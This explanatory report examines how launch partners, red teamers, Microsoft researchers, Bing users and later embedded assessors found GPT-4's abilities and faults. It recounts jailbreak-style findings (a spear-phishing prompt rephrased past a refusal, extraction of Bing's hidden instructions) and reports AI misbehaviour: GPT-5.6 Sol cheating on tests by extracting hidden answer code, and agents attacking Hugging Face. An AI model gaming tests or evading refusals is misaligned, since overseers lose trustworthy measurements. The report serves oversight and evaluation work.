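On the day it released GPT-4, OpenAI also published Evals, free software for testing language models. A developer supplies a list of questions and acceptable answers. The software gives the questions to a model and scores the replies, either by comparing them with the acceptable answers or by having a model grade them. OpenAI said it used Evals to find weaknesses in its models and to check that new versions had not got worse. It included a test made up of ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong, as an example for others to copy.

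OpenAI gave the example of a customer, Stripe, that used the software alongside human checks to measure the accuracy of its documentation tool. Suppose Stripe has 300 questions with approved answers, and its tool gets 270 right with one version of GPT-4 but only 255 with the next. Stripe can see which answers have gone wrong. If it sends the questions to OpenAI, the developers can reproduce the failures, which is much harder to do from a remark in a meeting.

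Stripe could also keep the results to itself. OpenAI did not publish the tool's score or any change it made to GPT-4 in response. Stripe's example shows that a partner used the software, but not that OpenAI learned anything from the results.

The launch partners already had GPT-4 when they found its faults. OpenAI gave other developers a reason to share their tests too. Those who contributed high-quality evals, or tests of the model, could get earlier access to GPT-4 through its API, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers.

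An eval for a model that adds 9 and 5 and gets 16 would be easy to write, but one for a tutor that gives in after half an hour of pestering would be much harder. Khan Academy dealt with part of this problem by publishing CoMTA, its set of real tutoring conversations. Because the set was public, it was also available to OpenAI's competitors, including Google, which used it.

### A customer who went to the board

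*Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, by Nathan Labenz, gives the most detailed account of trying to tell OpenAI what GPT-4 could do. Labenz, a customer outside the group of launch partners, says he received access in August 2022 for his company, Waymark, which makes short video adverts. OpenAI's email invited him to look beyond existing uses and explore new products. OpenAI was therefore asking ordinary customers to look for new uses at around the time it was approaching Khan Academy.

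Two weeks after GPT-4's launch, Labenz also described his tests in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. He co-hosts the podcast and later interviewed Jansepar on it. GPT-4 wrote a Waymark script from instructions alone, which no earlier model had managed. When he asked for opening sentences of exactly seven words, every one had seven, which is useful for Waymark because its adverts last 30 seconds. When he told GPT-4 about an odd lump that a dentist had left on his tooth, it recommended nearly the same treatment that another dentist had given him.

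Within two days he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the importance of the model could not be overstated. They were less sure, and in a customer interview they asked him whether the model could be useful for knowledge work, saying that earlier models hadn't been good enough to break through.

This might mean that a customer saw the value of GPT-4 before its makers did. Labenz thinks most of OpenAI's staff were not yet using AI intensively in their own work. But he also complained that they had a "no-comment policy" on everything, so they may have known more than they told him. One employee gave him a more ordinary explanation, that earlier models had seemed like a huge deal inside OpenAI and then turned out to matter less.

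Labenz also asked what OpenAI was doing about safety, and OpenAI let him into the red team's Slack channel. By his account, he worked on the model without pay for two months, at 80 hours a week, or about 640 hours in total. The most that any tester reported to Murgia was 40 hours.

He had a low opinion of the project. He counted about 30 participants, half of them active, and thought most had little idea how to write a prompt. He wrote that they often underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. If he was right, the red team missed some of the model's abilities because of poor prompting. His count is lower than OpenAI's figure of more than 50 experts, perhaps because he left before the testing ended.

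The early model worried Labenz because it would help with anything. It discussed ways to kill large numbers of people, and when he posed as an opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A later version was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still answered a blunt question about mass killing. Labenz reported all this to the staff running the project and to more senior people. He supported releasing GPT-4, which he didn't think was powerful enough to get out of control, but warned that OpenAI could not yet control its behaviour and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. OpenAI thanked him but would not tell him what conditions the model had to meet before release.

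Some friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz talk to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and staff removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside the company. The board member then wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of indiscretions and that she would take the matter up internally.

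OpenAI's side of this story is known only from what Labenz says its staff told him. He published his full account in November 2023, in the days after the board dismissed Altman. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast about global problems, dates the audio version to 22 November. In his interview that March, he had said only that the programme "wound down", and had not mentioned the board or his own removal from the programme. He later said he had feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI and publicising criminal uses of the model. These reasons are believable, but the fuller account appeared a year after the events, when many people wanted to know why the board distrusted Altman.

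OpenAI had some reason to complain, since Labenz had discussed an unreleased model with friends as well as with the board member. Telling the board member is easier to defend, because the board was responsible for overseeing OpenAI and she could hardly do that without knowing what the testers had found.

Other evidence also suggests that the board was poorly informed about GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. According to the excerpt, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. The episode concerns approvals rather than testers' reports, so it supports Labenz's general picture but not the details of his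 removal.

### What happened to the red team's warnings

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the experts' findings had prompted safety research and further testing. It said it had reduced many of the risks they identified, but that many remained. Labenz agreed that the released model was much safer. He particularly approved of OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, and guessed that OpenAI did this partly to try out its safeguards.

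One of Labenz's reports concerned a prompt he had written during the red teaming that made GPT-4 carry out spear phishing, in which a fraudster tricks a particular person with messages tailored to them. He wrote that the prompt worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, about a year after he left the red team. GPT-4 Turbo refused it but complied when he asked more subtly. He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. It is unclear whether his report contributed to the refusal.

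A public complaint could get a quicker response. The day after OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, Labenz posted on Twitter about some of its weaknesses, and Brockman sent him a private message. After GPT-4's launch, Labenz continued to report problems directly to OpenAI and didn't publicize the more harmful ones, to give the company time to fix them.

### What secrecy kept apart

In the autumn of 2022, Khan Academy and Duolingo were both trying to get GPT-4 to explain a learner's mistake correctly. Each could ask OpenAI for help, but the secrecy terms of Khan Academy's agreement with OpenAI kept it from comparing notes with Duolingo without OpenAI's permission. Only OpenAI could see that Khan Academy's tutor praising wrong algebra and Duolingo's app inventing grammar rules might be related problems.

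Members of the red team had more contact with each other through a shared Slack channel, where Labenz could read what others had tried. But OpenAI told them little about how it had trained the model, what it was doing about safety or when it planned to launch, so they couldn't judge whether OpenAI already knew about a fault they had found.

The public, meanwhile, had an outdated idea of what AI could do. While testing GPT-4, Labenz came across at least two research papers reporting that language models couldn't do certain tasks, one of which involved understanding subtle social situations. He tried the tasks on GPT-4, and it performed at about human level. He acknowledged that his tests were very limited, but the researchers who wrote the papers had no way of knowing that a model that might overturn their conclusions already existed. The safety researchers he consulted had heard rumours about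 GPT-4 but no credible summary of its abilities.

OpenAI had good reasons for some of this secrecy. Competitors would have liked to know how capable GPT-4 was, and an early model's advice on mass killing should not be public. Reports of faults could also have misled people if OpenAI fixed those faults before release. Labenz accepted much of this reasoning and still keeps his more effective phishing prompt to himself.

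After launch, people could talk more freely. Khan described the maths errors to a reporter, and members of the red team gave interviews. One of them, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's new plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, risked leaving humans "out of the loop".

By then it was hard for anyone else to check what the early testers had seen. A researcher who doubted Khan's story about the maths could not try the same sums on the model Khan had used the previous autumn. OpenAI could have made such checks possible by keeping the old versions available to researchers after launch, or by publishing the partners' test questions with each version's scores.

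### Which findings led to a change?

The table lists the main findings that partners and other early users passed to OpenAI. An effect counts as documented if a participant described it publicly, even without figures.

| Finding | Route | Recipient | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gets maths wrong | Khan Academy's direct contact | GPT-4's developers | OpenAI corrected bad labels in the training data, according to Khan |
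| Results of Khan Academy's December red teaming | Visit to OpenAI's offices | OpenAI staff | None documented |
| How a good tutor replies | Khan Academy's part in fine-tuning and RLHF | OpenAI, for training | Used in training, but no separate effect documented |
| GPT-4 invents reasons for language mistakes | Duolingo's training data | OpenAI, for training | No separate effect documented |
| GPT-4 writes faulty Icelandic | Volunteers' corrections, then Miðeind's datasets and tests | OpenAI, for training | Better Icelandic in later models |
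| GPT-4 passes the bar exam | Joint study with Casetext | OpenAI, for the technical report | OpenAI published the score and thanked the testers |
| GPT-4V invents objects and misses text | Be My Eyes pilot | OpenAI | OpenAI reported fewer and less severe errors, without a rate |
| Blind users want descriptions of people | Be My Eyes pilot | OpenAI | The app described faces again from September 2023 |
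| People ask about medicines, identities and CAPTCHAs | Samples of requests from the developer alpha | OpenAI | OpenAI said it refined its safeguards, but named no specific change |
| Accuracy of Stripe's documentation tool | OpenAI Evals | Stripe, and possibly OpenAI | None documented |
| GPT-4 is easier to build on than GPT-3.5 | Conversations with launch partners | OpenAI, for the system card | One sentence in the card, and no change to the model documented |
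| GPT-4 could transform professional work | Labenz's Slack messages and customer interview | OpenAI staff | None documented |
| GPT-4 helps with spear phishing | Labenz's red-team work | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo refused the original prompt, but no link to the report documented |
| OpenAI lacks control over GPT-4's behaviour | Labenz's reports and his conversation with a board member | OpenAI's leadership and board | OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team, and no change to the model documented |

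## How does partner testing compare with other ways of finding capabilities?

Launch partners were one of several groups that learned about GPT-4 in its first months. A team at Microsoft spent part of 2022 studying how intelligent the model was. From February 2023, members of the public chatted with it in Bing without knowing which model it was, and after the launch anyone who paid could test it.

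### What partners had that the red team lacked

OpenAI's red team mostly looked for dangerous behaviour, and its members spent at most 40 hours each on the model. Partners could put in far more work. If the whole red team worked 2,000 hours, the 100 employees Stripe took off their usual jobs would have matched that total in two and a half days.

Partners also had material that GPT-4 could not have memorised, such as the research on Morgan Stanley's internal websites and the new wrong answers that pupils typed into Khanmigo every day. Their staff also knew what a good answer looked like. The Icelandic volunteers, for example, could recognise bad grammar.

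Two other advantages, time with the model and number of users, were smaller than they seem, because only some partners had the model for months before its release and few had many users by then.

### Why the partners' reports are harder to trust

Most partners were selling products that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling to them. Many of the findings appeared in customer stories written by OpenAI, which was unlikely to feature a company that had tried the model and given up on it.

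Publishing only successes makes a model look better even if every published story is true. Stripe tested 50 ideas and found 15 strong candidates. If every good idea passed its trial, and one in ten bad ideas passed by luck, about four of the 15 would be bad. Readers couldn't tell which ones, because OpenAI didn't describe the trials or the 35 failures.

Few partners ran a proper comparison. Casetext's team gave the bar exam to both ChatGPT and GPT-4, but Miðeind's volunteers and Duolingo's prompt writers published no scores from before and after their work, and were not required to. OpenAI summarised the red team's findings in a system card, whereas a partner could keep a discovery to itself indefinitely, and had a commercial reason to if it had found a prompt that worked better than a rival's.

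Partners' reports of failure deserve more trust than their praise, since a company gains little by admitting that its tutor makes mistakes in maths. But even then, partners tended to report a fix along with the failure. Khan mentioned the bad maths while explaining that OpenAI had corrected it.

### Microsoft's unicorn

Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, gave some of its researchers early access to GPT-4. In March 2023, a group led by Sébastien Bubeck published a 155-page paper about the model, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The group argued that GPT-4 was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a human brain can.

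The group looked beyond the usual benchmarks because GPT-4 might have been trained on their questions, Bubeck explained in Microsoft Research's podcast interview *AI Frontiers* (2023). Google had hidden a code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, so that people could tell if a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

The researchers therefore made up tasks they thought nobody had written down before. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron's campaign for US president, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. They also asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on top.

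Their best-known test began with Bubeck's three-year-old daughter, who loved unicorns. He asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. The model had to write code for each shape and place it correctly. The drawing was abstract, but it had a horn and a tail. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to make the drawing a unicorn again, and it did.

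Adding a horn to the altered program is better evidence than drawing the unicorn. Bubeck was sure there were no TikZ unicorns online, but OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether it contained one. Even if GPT-4 had copied its unicorn, it still had to identify which lines of the altered program drew the head before it could put a horn there. OpenAI had published scores for writing short programs but none for drawing with them. Drawing with code is therefore a possible new ability, and a stronger candidate than reading the railway map in the Be My Eyes story, because the researchers varied the task.

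They also found a failure and proposed a cause. Bubeck gave GPT-4 the sum 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which is 588, and asked it to change one digit to change the result in a certain way. He didn't give the target in the interview, but if it were 595, a person could see that the total must rise by 7 and change the 3 to a 4. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random. Once it had written down a wrong choice, it made more mistakes in justifying it.

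Bubeck attributed GPT-4's reasoning errors to the way it writes, one word at a time and without a plan. OpenAI had already warned that the model made such errors and didn't check its work, so Bubeck's group contributed an explanation and a simple test for a known failure. Khanmigo's hidden notes were a way around the same weakness.

GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It beat every human user of the practice website on the Amazon interview. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4, since interviewers assume that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. The interview questions were probably easier than the hard LeetCode problems GPT-4 had mostly failed in OpenAI's own tests.

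Bubeck said GPT-4 labelled data better than the people who had originally labelled it, which is close to what Stripe reported about its reviewers. Neither gave an error rate in these accounts, and both Stripe and Bubeck's employer, Microsoft, did business with OpenAI. Still, the claim is a little more believable because two groups with different data made it.

### Objections to the Microsoft paper

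Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" was an example of companies turning research papers into "PR pitches". He noted that the paper's introduction acknowledged that its approach was subjective and informal. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, said that the behaviours were "not always consistent". One correct answer to a puzzle about stacking eggs doesn't show how often GPT-4 would get such puzzles right.

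Outsiders also couldn't check the results. The group had tested an early version without the later training against hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Microsoft's claim is plausible, given what OpenAI had reported about RLHF and exam scores. Anyone could give the released model the same tasks, but if it failed, the early version might still have succeeded.

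Sap's criticism applies most strongly to the title and to the paper's larger claims, such as the "true paradigm shift" in computer science that The Decoder quoted. The unicorn drawing is decent evidence that the early model could draw a unicorn, though it can't settle whether GPT-4 understands what one is. Microsoft had at least as large a stake in GPT-4 as any partner, but its researchers described failures as well as successes and said what they had asked the model to do.

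### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened its preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Ten days later, Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune that the chatbot had told a Washington Post reporter it felt "betrayed and angry" when the reporter identified themselves as a journalist. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the chatbot declared its love to a New York Times reporter and said the reporter's marriage was loveless.

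The trouble tended to start in sessions of 15 or more questions, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. It announced the limits in *The new Bing & Edge*, where it wrote that very long sessions could "confuse" the model and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later Microsoft explained that it was testing Bing in public because internal testing would not typically turn up such long chats.

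Some rough arithmetic supports this. If 1% of conversations are very long, and one in 1,000 of those goes badly wrong, the fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. Fifty testers who each held 100 ordinary conversations would have about a 5% chance of seeing it, whereas a million conversations with the public would produce about ten cases. But a small team told to test very long conversations would have a 63% chance of seeing the fault if it held 1,000 of them.

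In November 2022, a user of an earlier test version of Microsoft's chatbot complained on the company's support forum that it was misbehaving, and quoted the chatbot's reply that nobody would listen to such a report. That version may already have run on an early GPT-4. The complaint was public for nearly three months before Microsoft set limits on the chatbot.

It is hard to say how much GPT-4 itself contributed to the hostile replies, because Microsoft had added its own instructions and search results. One possible explanation is that one hostile reply led to more, because GPT-4 tended to stay consistent with what it had already written, as in Bubeck's sum. Ending the session removes the earlier replies from the text the model reads.

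Bing's users found a failure in long conversations, which OpenAI's published tests did not cover. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats, but many users wanted longer ones back, and Microsoft gradually raised the limit, eventually to 30 questions.

### What the public found

Bing's users also made one of the quickest discoveries. On 8 February, the day after the preview opened, a Stanford student called Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, including its codename, Sydney. Another user did the same the next day, and Microsoft confirmed within a week that the instructions were genuine. Hardly any partner could offer independent confirmation of a failure it had found.

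After the launch, researchers could test GPT-4 without asking OpenAI for early access. Song and colleagues, for example, used a two-step prompt to get better results from GPT-4 on grammar, an ability it was already known to have. Duolingo had started on the same problem a year earlier and had far more learners' mistakes to work from, but it published no comparable figures.

Martínez corrected the bar exam percentile OpenAI had reported, and the original team answered him in the press. People rarely debated partners' claims about tutoring or grammar in public like this, because the partners hadn't published enough for anyone to dispute.

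Customers now mostly can't repeat such tests, because OpenAI removed the original GPT-4 from its API on 23 October 2026.

### How long findings stayed private

| Source | Kinds of finding it mostly produced | Example | Time before the example was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | Better elicitation, new uses and some failures | Duolingo's prototype invents reasons for mistakes | Up to ten months |
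| OpenAI's red team | Failures, including dangerous behaviour | GPT-4 shortens research on weapons | Up to seven months |
| Microsoft's researchers | Possible new abilities and failures | The TikZ unicorn | Probably several months |
| Users of Bing's preview | Failures | Hostile replies in long chats | Days |
| Researchers after the launch | Better elicitation and corrections to earlier claims | The two-step grammar prompt | As long as the study took |

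Secrecy accounts for most of the delay before the launch. It can't account for the whole delay, since Duolingo didn't describe its prototype's mistakes until four months after GPT-4 came out. The table leaves out withheld abilities because OpenAI controlled them. Outsiders could only notice when OpenAI changed the rules, as blind testers did with the rules about faces.

Bing's users were the fastest to find out what the model could do, but they didn't know which model they were using. Until Microsoft confirmed on GPT-4's launch day that Bing was running it, anyone deciding whether to build a product on GPT-4 had no firm reason to think Bing's hostile replies were relevant to their decision.

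### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's safety reporting now covers outside testing more than it used to, but the testers are mainly specialists. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked who had tested the o3 model before release, OpenAI listed the US and British AI safety institutes and three specialist groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it included their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, laboratory planning and deception, among other things.

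None of the testers it named was a customer building a product. OpenAI still publicises customers' results, but in marketing such as its page on Morgan Stanley's evals, where it can leave out the error rates.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, favoured long simulated conversations about difficult situations because these were likely to reveal behaviour that "ordinary pre-deployment testing with real users" might miss. Microsoft had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Bing, where real users found problems that its staff had missed. Both lessons can be right, because users find problems that nobody thought of, and a simulation can then repeat a rare one thousands of times.

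Outside testers also often received only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Testing at that stage could not have caught the incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

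### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave desks, equipment and internal tools to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) called the access "employee-like" and said the aim was to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

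OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Their terms differ a good deal from those of earlier testers:

| Tester | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy, 2022–23 | GPT-4, and regular contact with OpenAI's staff | Secrecy agreement before the launch |
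| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, and the models' raw reasoning | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like | Publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from late 2026 | Six people for four months, with agreed limits | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
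| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

A company's right to approve what testers publish doesn't always keep out unfavorable findings. In the June post, METR (2026) reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tests more often than it had caught any other public model in the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. But readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

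Under a newer agreement, Transluce can report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI isn't paying it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A board committee will get the full version of its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) prevent OpenAI from removing a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

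These rights have already proved useful at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still give its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. A reader of OpenAI's customer stories can't tell whether anything is missing from them.

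OpenAI's programme has drawn criticism as falling short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

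OpenAI also wants time to respond to a problem before it becomes public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a period for fixing what they find. Waiting makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could use before it is fixed, but it delays a warning to people who already rely on the model.

The first assessments at OpenAI cover alignment and safeguards. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo is checking whether models work against their developers. None of the four assessors is responsible for testing whether a model can teach fractions or read a crumpled label, so OpenAI still depends on customers and their users to find that out.
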